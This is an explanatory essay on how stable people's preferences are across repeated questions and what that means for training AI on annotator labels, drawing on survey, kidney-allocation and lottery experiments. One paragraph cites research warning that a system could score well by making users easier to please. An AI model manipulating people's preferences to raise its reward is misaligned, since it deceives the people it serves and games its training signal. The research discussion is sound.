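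A question with lopsided answers can help decide between the two accounts. Suppose 61% of all answers favor side A. If Converse is right, people who changed their answer have no opinion, so they should split evenly the third time. If everyone has an attitude and the same error rate, 61% of those who changed should pick A, like the population as a whole. A fourth interview would also help. Given the 65% agreement above, 26% of people should give each answer twice under Converse's account, compared with 18% under Achen's.

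Testing the sampling account requires changing what people have in mind. If interviewers raise the subject of taxes before the third interview, people with mixed considerations should shift their answers in a predictable direction, while those with firm opinions should not. Zaller and Feldman also predicted that people who mention conflicting considerations would change their answers more often.

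Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder returned to the dispute in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged people's answers to several questions on the same issue and found the averages much more stable over time than single answers. They took this as support for Achen, since averaging reduces measurement error.

However, averaging would also raise stability in a population like the one Converse described. If 30% of people have firm views on an issue and 70% answer every question at random, the correlation between two interviews is 0.30 for a single question but about 0.81 for an average of ten. Random answers cancel out and leave that 70% near the middle of the scale, while people with firm views stay at the ends. Both accounts therefore predict a higher correlation, but each person's average might help distinguish between them. Under Achen's account, almost everyone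 should settle on one side of the scale or the other.

### Whether validity has to come first

These tests aren't possible in the PRISM and PluriHarms analyses because they mostly compare two ratings of a given item or pair. The dispute still matters for the claim that validity must be established before aggregation.

Combining labels is useless if every annotator's p is exactly 0.5, but low retest agreement doesn't show that it is. If p is 0.6, annotators repeat their choice only 52% of the time, yet about 600 of 1,000 annotators, give or take 15, will pick the better-liked response. A developer who discarded labels that failed a retest would lose this information.

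Unstable answers do more damage when many people react to the same irrelevant feature. If half of the annotators have no preference but tend to pick whichever answer comes second, collecting more labels will strengthen the bias. Measuring validity first would help, but the developer would need to vary the order of the answers as well as repeat the question.

A follow-up with PRISM participants provides some evidence that their ratings contained real preferences. Kirk and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to train two versions of a Llama model, one on everyone's ratings combined and one that also adapted to each person. Two years later, returning participants saw one answer from each of four models without knowing which was which. They chose the personalized version 31.8% of the time and the combined one 28.5%, compared with 22.0% for the original model. If most of the ratings had been random,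 training on them should not have helped.

Some of this advantage came from the trained models writing longer answers, which participants tended to choose. The personalized model kept a significant advantage after the researchers adjusted for length, while the combined model's advantage shrank more. Adapting to individuals added only a small gain, which was borderline statistically significant. This could mean that participants' lasting tastes were similar, or that about 49 noisy ratings per person were too few to learn how their tastes differed.

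## Choices between kidney patients repeated over two weeks

For two papers on kidney allocation, researchers had people make the same choice up to 20 times, which shows far more about a person's consistency than a single retest. They wanted to know whether a one-time survey is a sound basis for training an AI system on people's moral preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues ran two experiments for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and several of them then ran a larger one for *Moral Change or Noise?*.

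### Six repeated pairs among sixty

In all three experiments, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients per session and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. They could not call a tie. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

In one of these pairs, S2C1, patient A would gain 25 years of life from a transplant, had two elderly dependents, had waited five years, could work 10 hours a week afterwards and had a normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependent, had waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week afterwards and was overweight.

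Boerstler and colleagues held ten sessions over two weeks. Each repeated pair appeared once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. They analyzed only people who had answered at least half of the 600 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. The larger experiment had five planned sessions about two days apart, and each repeated pair appeared twice per session, as in Study Two. Of its 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five.

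People who keep returning to a survey for two weeks are probably more conscientious than most, and the researchers also discarded sessions in which someone failed an attention check. A typical annotator may be less consistent than these participants.

### Converting modal share to a flip rate

Both papers report modal share under the name "response stability". In Study Two, it averaged 99.0 to 99.6% on three pairs that the researchers expected to be easy, and 85.8 to 87.9% on three controversial pairs. In the larger experiment, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The abstracts describe the rate of such departures as how often participants changed their responses, which readers could easily mistake for a flip rate.

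Because people vary in how consistent they are, an average modal share gives only a range for the flip rate. A share of 94% corresponds to a flip rate of 6 to 11%, and a share of 80% to one of 20 to 32%.

These ranges are slightly too low because having few repeats also inflates the modal share. Participants in the larger experiment completed about four sessions on average, so they saw each pair about eight times. Correcting for the inflation multiplies the flip rate by 8/7, which puts it between 7 and 13% on the most stable pair and between 23 and 37% on the least stable one.

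For Study Two, the published standard deviations allow a better estimate. If M is the average modal share, S is its standard deviation across participants and n is the number of times each person saw the pair, then

flip rate = 2 × [M(1 − M) − S²] × n/(n − 1).

For S2C1, M is 0.858, S is 0.141 and n averages about 18. Using M alone gives a flip rate of 24%, or 76% retest agreement. The full formula gives a flip rate of 22%, or 78% agreement.

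### How much of the disagreement lasts

Participants chose patient A in S2C1 63.2% of the time, so two people drawn at random would agree about 53% of the time (0.632² + 0.368²). The table repeats this calculation for all three controversial pairs. Boerstler and colleagues do not report the figures in the last three columns, which are calculated from their published averages.

| Pair | Choices of patient A | Average modal share | Retest agreement | Agreement between people | Gap |
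|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 78% | 53% | 25 points |
| S2C2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 79% | 50% | 29 points |
| S2C3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 82% | 60% | 22 points |

For S2C1, two different people disagreed 47% of the time, while the same person's repeated choices differed 22% of the time. The 25-point gap comes from lasting differences between people. By the variance identity, it means that people's probabilities of choosing patient A had a standard deviation of about 0.35. The sample was small, but a gap of about 11 points would remain even if sampling error had shifted both kinds of agreement by their full 95% margins in the directions that narrow the gap.

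On the three easy pairs, people reversed themselves about 1 to 2% of the time and disagreed with each other just as rarely. We would expect this if everyone had the same preference and slipped on at most 1% of answers. Christiano and colleagues built a much higher slip rate into their reward model, which assumed that 10% of answers were random and so 5% were wrong. If people slipped as rarely on the controversial pairs as on the easy ones, slips would explain at most 2 percentage points of the 22% flip rate for S2C1.

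The spread of modal shares is also relevant to the old dispute about unstable survey answers. Converse believed that some voters had firm views and the rest answered at random. If the same were true of participants answering S2C1, about a third would have to be choosing at random to produce the average modal share of 85.8%, and modal shares would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. If everyone instead leaned equally strongly towards one patient or the other, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points. The observed standard deviation was 14 points, so many participants must have had intermediate leanings, choosing one patient perhaps 70% or 90% of the time, and these leanings must have differed in strength as well as direction.

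### Haste and complexity explain little

Boerstler and colleagues first tested whether people changed their answers because they rushed. When they dropped answers that took less than three seconds, average stability in Study Two fell from 93.1% to 93.0%. Keeping only answers of nine seconds or more lowered it to 92.1%. However, slow answers come more often from hard pairs, which could hide a benefit from removing hasty ones.

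Comparing answers to the same pair avoids the problem, and haste did not cause the reversals there either. Answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on all three controversial pairs. On S2C2, for example, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

The number of differences between the patients didn't matter much. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five features, just as they did in the controversial pairs, yet participants were 99.0% stable. One patient would gain 15 more years of life, had more dependents and had waited longer. The other's only advantage was being able to work more hours, a feature that people tend to ignore. Choices were unstable when features that mattered to the participant favored different patients.

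### Close calls

To measure how close a choice was, the researchers used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature. A patient's priority score is the sum of the weighted features, and a smaller difference between the two patients' scores means a closer choice. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, participants with a larger difference were more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.54. *Moral Change or Noise?* found the same pattern, with the modal share 4.3 points higher for each extra unit of difference on the Bradley–Terry scale.

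Each analysis has a flaw that could inflate the association. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs, so someone who wavered on S2C1 would tend to get similar scores for its two patients. The larger experiment excluded the repeated pairs when estimating the weights, but it used the raw weights. These depend on the ratio of preference to noise, so someone who answers erratically gets small weights, which make every pair look like a close call. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since neither analysis has both flaws, the association is probably real.

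Interviews suggest how people decide close calls. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people to talk through their choices, including two pairs from the earlier study that had often produced changes. The interviewees' descriptions match S2C1 and S2C2. One person decided S2C1 quickly because every feature they cared about favored patient A. Another felt indecisive on S2C2 and decided by the years of life gained. A third thought that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out" and chose whoever had waited longest.

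A person who uses a different tiebreaker on another day can reverse the choice without changing their general view of who should get a kidney. Missing information could also cause reversals. Some interviewees wanted to know more about the patients, and Keswani and colleagues point out that people may fill such gaps with different assumptions each time.

Four of the 20 also changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that working hours should be irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This looks more like a change of preference, though the interviewers' questions may have prompted it, and nobody checked whether the new view lasted.

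### Whether this is more than random noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that the instability is not just "random noise", because it is associated with how difficult the choice was, how many features a person used and how long they took. These associations rule out careless errors that are equally common on every pair, but they are consistent with a fixed preference combined with random choice. The Bradley–Terry model predicts more reversals on close pairs even when a person's preferences never change, and standard models of decision time predict slower answers on those pairs.

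Random choice could even produce the association with using many features. The researchers measured feature use by fitting a logistic model to the participant's 60 answers in a session, and a model fitted to so few answers will give weight to features that had no influence. Suppose someone's choices depend weakly on one feature (a true weight of 0.5, with all features scaled to the same spread) and not at all on the other seven. The standard error of each estimated weight is about 0.26, so the seven irrelevant features will get weights averaging about 0.2 in size, which add up to nearly three times the real weight. The participant would appear to be weighing eight features, even though their answers were mostly noise.

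Better evidence of change would be a person's choices growing less alike over time, since noise around a fixed preference doesn't increase with the interval. The researchers trained a separate model on each session and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed in their predictions for 10,000 random pairs, corrected for chance. This measure, which they call *model stability*, fell as the time between sessions increased, but the correlation was only −0.12. Some people's priorities probably shifted over the two weeks, though not by much on average.

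Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison without the time element. In Study Two, models from different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 88.6% for models trained on simulated people who always followed one fixed rule. The researchers took the difference as evidence that real participants had changed how they decided. But ordinary inconsistency would also lower agreement, even if a participant's weights stayed fixed, so a fairer baseline would add random choice to the simulation.

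The researchers were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often as models of the same person, on 73.4% of pairs. This was partly because the between-person models learned from all of a participant's sessions, while the within-person models learned from only one. The within-person models had up to ten times less data and therefore more estimation error, which lowered the agreement between models of the same person. The repeated pairs don't have this problem, and on those the gap between within-person and between-person agreement was 22 to 29 points. However, those pairs were unusually contested, so the gap over all pairs would be smaller.

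Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied a different kind of moral choice. They asked people three times about dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice a few people to save others, and between 8% and 20% switched sides. According to a summary of the research, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), changes between the first two rounds tended not to persist in the third. If new arguments had persuaded people, they should usually have kept their new answers. The researchers found no evidence that people changed their answers because they had become more confident, and scores on tests of reflective thinking didn't predict who would change.

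### Four groups of participants

The authors of *Moral Change or Noise?* split participants at the median on both response stability and model stability, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, after starting with a more complex approach |
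| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed the weight given to each |

The people with stable answers seem to have simplified their decisions as they went along. Constant noise doesn't easily explain this, because it would leave the apparent complexity of their choices unchanged. The people with unstable answers but stable models seem to have had settled priorities and faced many close decisions, so small influences reversed individual answers but not the overall pattern.

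The last group is the most ambiguous. Its members may have kept revising their priorities, or they may simply have answered more randomly, which would also make the estimated weights vary between sessions. They answered faster than the group with unstable answers and stable models, which suggests less deliberation. The paper reports a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and the shift in their weights, but it measures that shift by adding up the changes from every session so far. This total can only rise, so even pure noise would give a high correlation.

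The grouping may also depend on how many sessions people completed. The paper defines a person's overall model stability as a sum over consecutive sessions, though an average would have been safer. Unless the researchers adjusted for missing sessions, the 86 people who completed only three would tend to look unstable because their sums had fewer terms.

### What unstable answers do to prediction

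Models trained on each participant's own answers made more errors for the less stable participants. With a neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points with a version of GPT-2, an older language model, trained on everyone's answers together. This model did worse than the personal models in every group, which fits the evidence that people had lasting differences, though the models also differed in design.

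Some of the 16 points reflect people's inconsistency rather than a failure to learn what they wanted. If one person gives their usual answer 97% of the time and another 83%, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would still be wrong 3% of the time for the first and 17% for the second. Noisy answers also make preferences harder to learn, and changes in preference make old training data less relevant. The published error rates combine all three effects.

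Only the effect of changing preferences should grow with time. In the least stable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session did make more errors as the number of choices since training increased. For models trained on the first session, the paper's regression implies that the error rate rose by about 4 percentage points over the remaining sessions, compared with 2 points in the most stable group. This could be because participants' priorities changed, but it could also be because they got tired of the survey and answered more carelessly. Training models on a late session and predicting the earlier ones would help to distinguish these explanations. If priorities changed, errors should increase for sessions further back in time, whereas if participants became more careless, their early answers should be the easiest to predict.

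### How patients differ from chatbot responses

People disagreed with each other about the controversial kidney pairs more than annotators usually do about chatbot responses, yet they reversed their own choices only about a fifth of the time. The ten ChatGPT users in the three-day retest reversed at most 32% of their answers. People can therefore disagree strongly with each other while staying fairly consistent themselves, but the kidney figures are not a good estimate of the flip rate for preference labels.

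Participants in these studies saw each kidney patient described in a list of four to eight facts, and in the two earlier experiments they typically decided in five to seven seconds. Comparing two chatbot responses can mean reading several paragraphs, and an annotator may notice an error one time and miss it the other, so slips are probably more common than in the kidney studies.

Judging 60 similar pairs in a row also lets people develop a rule, such as always favoring the patient who will live longest, and apply it again the next day. Annotators who move from a poem to a coding question to medical advice have less chance to do this. But most participants had probably never considered the life-and-death questions in the kidney study, while many annotators have long experience of what they like in an explanation or an email.

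The researchers also chose the six repeated pairs because they were unusually easy or contested, so an average over them would not represent a typical kidney choice or a typical pair of chatbot responses.

### Which of two conflicting answers should count

If a person chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, a developer could train on the earlier answer, the later one, both or neither. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that the right option depends on why the answer changed, but acknowledges that developers can seldom tell why from records of choices alone.

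If the variation is random, both answers are evidence about the same underlying preference, and the later one should not count for more. If someone favors patient A with a fixed probability of 0.85, a developer who uses only their latest answer will misread the preference 15% of the time. Taking the majority of five answers reduces that to about 3%.

If a person has changed their mind, the majority of their choices can reflect a view they no longer hold. Someone who chose A in the first six sessions and B in the last four would still count as favoring A. Some training methods give recent choices more weight for this reason, but they lose good information when the variation is random.

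Later answers aren't always better, even when the change is real. The participants who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should follow their later choices. Or they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their earlier choices reflect more careful thought. There is a little evidence for shortcuts, because at the end of the study people in the two groups with stable answers still rated more features as important than their choices suggested they were using. But people often list considerations that sound relevant, whether or not they act on them.

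When two patients are closely matched, neither may have the stronger claim. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) tested the effect of letting people express indecision. One group of 62 people answered 15 kidney questions with the option to flip a coin, while another 60 had to choose a patient. The paper argues that indecision differs from random choice, so a developer can't assume that undecided people who have to choose will split evenly. If they tend to choose by the same feature, such as waiting time, their answers will show a preference for that feature that they might not endorse as a policy.

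A further difficulty arises when an AI system helps cause the change in preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that alignment methods may be unsound if they assume fixed preferences while the system influences what people want. A rule that always follows the latest answer would be risky, because a system could score well by making its users easier to please. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would judge a change partly by how it came about, including whether the person endorses it on reflection and whether manipulation caused it.

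They also note in their review of the psychology that choosing can change a preference. People often come to place more value on the option they picked, especially if their initial preference was weak. Asking someone about S2C1 20 times could therefore create some of the consistency the researchers were trying to measure.

Developers could also ask people directly. Kirk and colleagues did this for general principles by inviting returning participants to edit their old descriptions of good AI behavior. The edits averaged 57 characters across all participants, or about 120 for those who changed anything. The same approach could work for individual choices. An annotator shown both of their answers to S2C1 might stand by one and explain what changed, or might decide that the patients have equal claims. Developers could record that last answer only if their labels allowed ties.

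## Repeated choices between lotteries, and a model that separates error from change

Economists began asking people the same question twice because their main theory of risky decisions ruled out reversals. Under expected utility theory, each amount of money has a fixed value to a person, who always picks the gamble with the higher average value. Someone who prefers a gamble today should therefore prefer it tomorrow. Psychologists had already seen judgments vary. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone described how a person who compares the same two lights several times will sometimes call one brighter and sometimes the other. He ranked the lights by how often each was judged brighter.

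Gambles are convenient for studying reversals because the experimenter knows exactly what each option contains and can calculate roughly how much two options differ, which nobody can do for two chatbot responses.

### From poker dice to a hundred pairs

Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, describes how Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee brought Thurstone's idea into economics. In 1949 they had ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen decide repeatedly whether to accept a bet on a roll of five dice. Players who accepted lost 5 cents if the roll failed to beat a displayed poker hand and won a stated sum if it succeeded. Mosteller and Nogee varied the sum until they found the one at which a person accepted the bet half the time, which they defined as the point of indifference.

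By this definition, a person is indifferent to an offer when the flip rate is 50%, and the rate falls as the offer becomes more or less attractive. The experiment therefore produced a different flip rate for every offer. Mosteller and Nogee published the results in 1951 as curves of what money was worth to each person, but one student answered too erratically for them to draw a curve.

Later economists had several rivals to expected utility theory and needed to know how many apparent violations of it were noise. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two occasions and used the answers to test whether the newer theories fitted better. Repeating the questions helps because it shows how often people reverse their choices, and a person who reverses often will sometimes violate any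 theory by accident.

### Flip rates on hard and easy pairs

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose one lottery from each of ten pairs. Each pair appeared three times, well spread out, and the students didn't know that questions would repeat. The researchers paid them for one randomly chosen decision.

In six of the pairs, one lottery was plainly better. One of these pairs offered a sure 85 tokens, worth $4.25, against equal chances of 12, 14, 16 or 96 tokens. The other four pairs were hard. In one, participants chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery paying 32, 45, 45 or 56.

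Agranov and Ortoleva found that 90% of participants varied their answers on at least one pair. This share is not a flip rate. When a pair is shown three times, two of the three comparisons between showings are reversals for anyone who varies on it, so the flip rate for that pair is exactly two-thirds of the share of people who varied.

In the first of three experiments for *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) showed 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries four times each. With four showings, the flip rate is between half and two-thirds of the share of students whose choices varied. The last column of the table is calculated from these relationships.

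| Experiment | Pairs | Varied on a typical pair | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Ortoleva, spread out | Four hard | 46% | 31% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva, spread out | Six with a clear winner | 2% | 1% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva, in a row | Four hard | 41% | 27% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, spread out | Four hard | 50% | 25–34% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, spread out | 30 new pairs | 16% | 8–11% |
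| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, spread out | Two easy | 1.5% | About 1% |

Across all 37 pairs in the second experiment, the flip rate was about 10%. The rate on the hard lotteries is close to the upper bound of 32% for the ChatGPT users who judged pairs again after three days. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the rate on the hard lotteries depends on which pairs the researchers considered hard.

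### Three accounts of where the variation comes from

A *random utility* model gives each option a stable value and adds fresh noise to every comparison. The Bradley–Terry model is the version with logistic noise. If the noise has the same spread for every pair, reversals should be most common for the pairs whose values are closest.

*Trembling* models assume that people know what they want but have the same chance of slipping on every choice. The flip rate should then be the same for every pair, however close the options are. The lottery data clearly contradict this, since a flip rate of 31% implies slips on 19% of choices, while a rate of about 1% implies slips on fewer than 1%.

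In a *random preference* model, a person's taste varies from one choice to the next. In the hard pair described above, someone who values tokens in proportion to their number will take the even chance of 10 or 90, which averages 50 tokens against 44.5 for the other gamble. Someone more cautious, who values tokens by their square root, will take the other gamble, which is worth a sure 44 tokens or so to them, against 40 for the first. A person who is bold on one occasion and cautious on the next will reverse the choice, even if the preference is clear each time. Reversals should be most common on pairs where the person's varying tastes favor each option equally often.

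Random utility and random preference models differ most on pairs in which one option dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every outcome and better in some. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's pairs offered a sure 17 tokens against an even chance of 17 or 18. The average payoffs differ by only half a token, so a simple random utility model predicts frequent reversals. A random preference model predicts none, because no taste for risk could make the sure 17 better. The flip rate was about 4%, compared with 26% on a hard pair whose average payoffs differed by 7.25 tokens.

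Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found few reversals on a dominated pair and regard this as evidence for random preference. But random preference can't be the whole explanation, because *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli's repeat of Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, found that 24% of participants varied their answers on at least one question with a dominated option. Random preference with a small chance of error would fit these results better than any of the three accounts alone.

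The same distinction matters for chatbot responses. Suppose an annotator compares a response with a copy that contains one small factual error. A random utility model would treat the two as nearly equal in value. Under random preference, an annotator who notices the error should pick the original every time. An annotator choosing between a brief answer and a thorough one might reverse their choice often under either model.

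### Asking three times in a row

In all three accounts, people vary their choices without intending to. Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether some people do it on purpose. In a later part of the experiment, they showed participants seven of the pairs three times in a row and told them beforehand about the repetition. Even then, 71% of participants varied their choice at least once, almost always on hard pairs.

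They also answered hard pairs quickly, with a median time of 7 seconds for the first showing and 2 seconds for the second and third. Two seconds is about as long as it took to move the mouse, so most of them can't have reconsidered the lotteries. When asked afterwards why they had varied their choices, 79% gave reasons that two independent coders classed as deliberate, and another 12% said they had changed their minds. Nobody described it as a mistake. One participant wrote that some options "were not clearly better, would give each a try."

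In the earlier part of the experiment, participants could also pay one token (5 cents) to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. This is hard to explain under expected utility theory, because the expected utility of a random mixture is an average of the two lotteries' utilities, so it can't exceed the higher one.

Agranov and Ortoleva explain it with a model in which a person has several ways of valuing money and judges each lottery by the most pessimistic of them. If one lottery looks poor by one standard and the other looks poor by another, mixing them avoids a very poor result by either standard. Similarly, an annotator might reasonably switch between two chatbot responses when one is more accurate and the other is kinder.

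The way inconsistency was spread across participants also suggests that some followed a plan. If everyone had been equally likely to vary their answers on each hard pair, independently, 91% would have varied on at least one when the repeats were spread out, and 90% did. For repeats in a row, the same calculation gives 88%, but only 70% varied. Some people apparently decided to stay with one answer once they knew the question would repeat, while others decided to spread their choices.

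Choices varied similarly in short follow-up experiments with higher stakes and other kinds of choice. Half of 26 students varied their choices when the lotteries paid ten times as much. The share was 34% among 47 students choosing between payments now and in two weeks, and 42% among 57 students dividing money between themselves and two others.

### How far deliberate variation goes

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes like to randomize when the opportunity is obvious. They also point out that announcing the repeats may have led participants to think the researchers wanted varied answers. Their main disagreement is over ordinary repeats, which are spread out and unannounced.

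Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested 30 new pairs of lotteries, many of them between hard and easy, and found that people became steadily more consistent as the gap in expected utility grew. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that differences in expected utility explained little of the variation once they accounted for whether a pair was hard. But the average payoffs in their study differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so labeling a pair "hard" already captured most of the difference in value and left little for a separate measure to explain.

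They then tested directly whether people vary their choices to get a mixture of the two lotteries. After the repeated choices, participants could pick an urn holding four balls, each standing for one of the lotteries. Someone who wanted lottery A three times in four could choose an urn with three A balls. If they had varied their earlier choices to get this mixture, they should have chosen A in three of the four repeats.

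Participants chose a mixed urn 945 times, and the mixture matched their earlier choices in only 15% of cases. An exact match is a strict standard, because they hadn't known how many repeats to expect. But if they had chosen at random each time, with the same probabilities as their urn, about 40% should have matched. In 61% of cases, they had picked the same lottery all four times before choosing a mixture.

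The two behaviors were still related. Participants chose a mixed urn for 51% of the pairs on which they had varied their choice and 19% of the pairs on which they had not, probably because close choices encourage both behaviors. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* also found that ordinary random choice explained most of the mixtures people chose, and a taste for mixing explained only a small share.

In another experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offered 221 people a coin flip. Participants took it 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost money. The same participants saw seven pairs eight times each, and 90% noticed the repeats. Of those who noticed, 84% said they had tried to be consistent. In ordinary retests, people trying to repeat their old answers may therefore be a bigger problem than people deliberately varying them.

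### The true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum contrasts two explanations for why people's choices vary. In the first, which Michel Regenwetter and colleagues used, people draw a new preference for every choice. In the second, the true-and-error model, people keep the same true preferences throughout a session, so any reversals within the session are errors, but their true preferences can change between sessions.

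To use the model, a researcher shows each pair twice within a session, with other pairs in between, and repeats the whole session on another day. Let e be the chance of an error on any one showing. A reversal within a session requires an error on exactly one of the two showings, so the within-session flip rate is

W = 2e(1 − e).

If people reverse 32% of their choices within a session, e(1 − e) is 0.16 and e is 0.2. The other solution, 0.8, would mean people usually chose the option they liked less.

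The next step is to compare answers from different sessions. If the true preference is the same, the flip rate is again 32%. If it has switched, two correct answers will differ, and the answers will match only if exactly one of them is an error. The flip rate is then 68%. With c as the share of true preferences that switched, the between-session flip rate is

B = (1 − c)W + c(1 − W),

which gives

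c = (B − W)/(1 − 2W).

Suppose people reverse 41% of their choices between sessions. Then c = 0.09/0.36, or 25%. An increase of only nine points implies that a quarter of preferences switched, because errors cause many reversals without a switch and hide some switches.

The full pattern of four answers is a further check. With an error rate of 0.2 and no switching between sessions, about 5% of pairs should receive the same answer twice in the first session and the opposite answer twice in the second. If a quarter of preferences switched, that share would rise to 14%.

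In this model, errors also distort vote totals. If 70% of people truly prefer response A and everyone errs 20% of the time, A will receive only 62% of the votes.

### When near-indifference passes for error

The most serious objection is that the error rate can include much more than mistakes. The model would assign an error rate of 0.2 to a person who picks the wrong option by accident a fifth of the time, and also to a person who picks A only four-fifths of the time because the options are close. If a person has no preference between the two options, the model would estimate an error rate near 0.5, although neither choice is wrong.

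The error rate in the model can differ from pair to pair. In Agranov and Ortoleva's data, it would be below 1% on pairs with a clear winner and about 19% on hard pairs. Participants had little reason to misclick more often on hard pairs, though they may have miscalculated more, so most of the estimated error on those pairs probably reflects lotteries that were close in value or tastes that varied.

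The comparison between sessions is useful even if nobody can say what caused the variation within them. Let p₁ and p₂ be a person's probabilities of choosing A in the two sessions. If W is the average of the two within-session flip rates, then

B − W = average of (p₁ − p₂)².

If people are nearly indifferent between two lotteries and remain so, their indifference raises the flip rates within and between sessions equally, so it cancels out when the two rates are compared. The same is true if their preferences vary randomly from choice to choice but always come from the same distribution. If people reverse more choices between sessions than within them, something changed from one session to the next.

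They don't show how it changed, however. The rates of 32% and 41% could mean that a quarter of preferences switched sides. The same rates would arise if p rose from 0.61 to 0.91 on half of the pairs and fell from 0.91 to 0.61 on the rest. In that case, no preference would have switched sides, but people would have become surer about some pairs and less sure about others.

Carelessness can also change from one session to the next. If a person with fixed preferences makes mistakes on 10% of choices in the first session and 30% in the second, the between-session flip rate is four percentage points higher than the within-session average.

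Memory can produce a larger false signal, because it lowers the within-session flip rate more than the between-session rate. Suppose the true error rate is 0.2 and no preferences change. If people recognize 30% of the repeats within a session and give their old answer, but recognize none from the earlier session, the within-session flip rate falls to 22.4% while the between-session rate stays at 32%. The formula would then give 17% as the share of preferences that switched.

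The model also needs a lot of data. *The Individual True and Error Model* (2020) notes that experiments often require several sessions of an hour or more, especially when researchers analyze each person separately. Detecting the difference between 32% and 41% with 80% probability would take about 450 independent comparisons of each kind.

### What response times add

People usually take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally, so response time might help distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

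In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use response times to solve a problem with choice frequencies. Even if a person picks A over B 80% of the time, we can't conclude that they value A more on average unless we make assumptions about the noise. For example, if A seems better by one unit on 80% of occasions and worse by five units on the other 20%, A is worse by 0.2 units on average.

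Response times can rule out cases like this if people choose faster when the difference feels larger. Over many repeats of the same pair, we can count how often the person chose A and how often B within two seconds, within three seconds, and so on. If A is at least level with B at every cutoff, then feelings of any given strength or more favor A at least as often as B, so A's average value must be at least as high as B's. In the example, the feelings in favor of B are stronger, so the choices of B would come first. A would be behind at the early cutoffs, and the test would not support the conclusion that A has the higher average value.

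*Time Will Tell* shows that, under the stronger assumption of symmetric noise, response times can also reveal preferences between options the person never compared. If the noise also has the same distribution on every pair, as in the Bradley–Terry model, response times can even predict choice probabilities for new pairs.

The method fails when something other than preference strength determines response time. When Agranov and Ortoleva showed hard pairs three times in a row, participants gave different answers within two seconds. They were probably carrying out a plan, but such short times would suggest strong preferences in opposite directions. Practice also shortens response times. When the hard pairs were spread out, the average fell from 14.3 seconds on the first showing to 9.6 on the second and 7.2 on the third.

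Adamo and Coricelli point out that quick answers can come from expertise or impulse, and slow ones from careful thought or inexperience. They found that the mouse's path towards the chosen option predicted variation better than response time did. In the kidney studies, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, but those comparisons involved short lists of facts that took little time to read.

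For chatbot responses, the signal may be too weak to use. In a common model of decision time, the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. In its simplest form, the average decision time, as a share of the time for an evenly balanced choice, is

(2p − 1) / (½ ln(p/(1 − p))).

This comes to 87% for p = 0.8, 61% for p = 0.95 and 43% for p = 0.99. If an annotator takes a minute to read two responses and another ten seconds to decide when they seem equally good, the 70-second total would fall by only about 1.3 seconds at p = 0.8, which ordinary differences in reading speed would easily hide.

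## An experiment that secretly swapped annotators' choices, and what wrong labels do to a reward model

Researchers usually study unstable choices by asking the same question again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) instead asked annotators to choose between two AI responses only once, then showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. The paper also tests whether AI judges accept a false account of their own choices, and measures how wrong labels affect a reward model. The swapping experiment does not measure how often annotators reverse their labels. The work on wrong labels is more informative about how such reversals affect a developer.

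### Fifty annotators and 200 swapped choices

The method comes from research on choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces and then explain their choice. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, so participants gave their explanation while looking at the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

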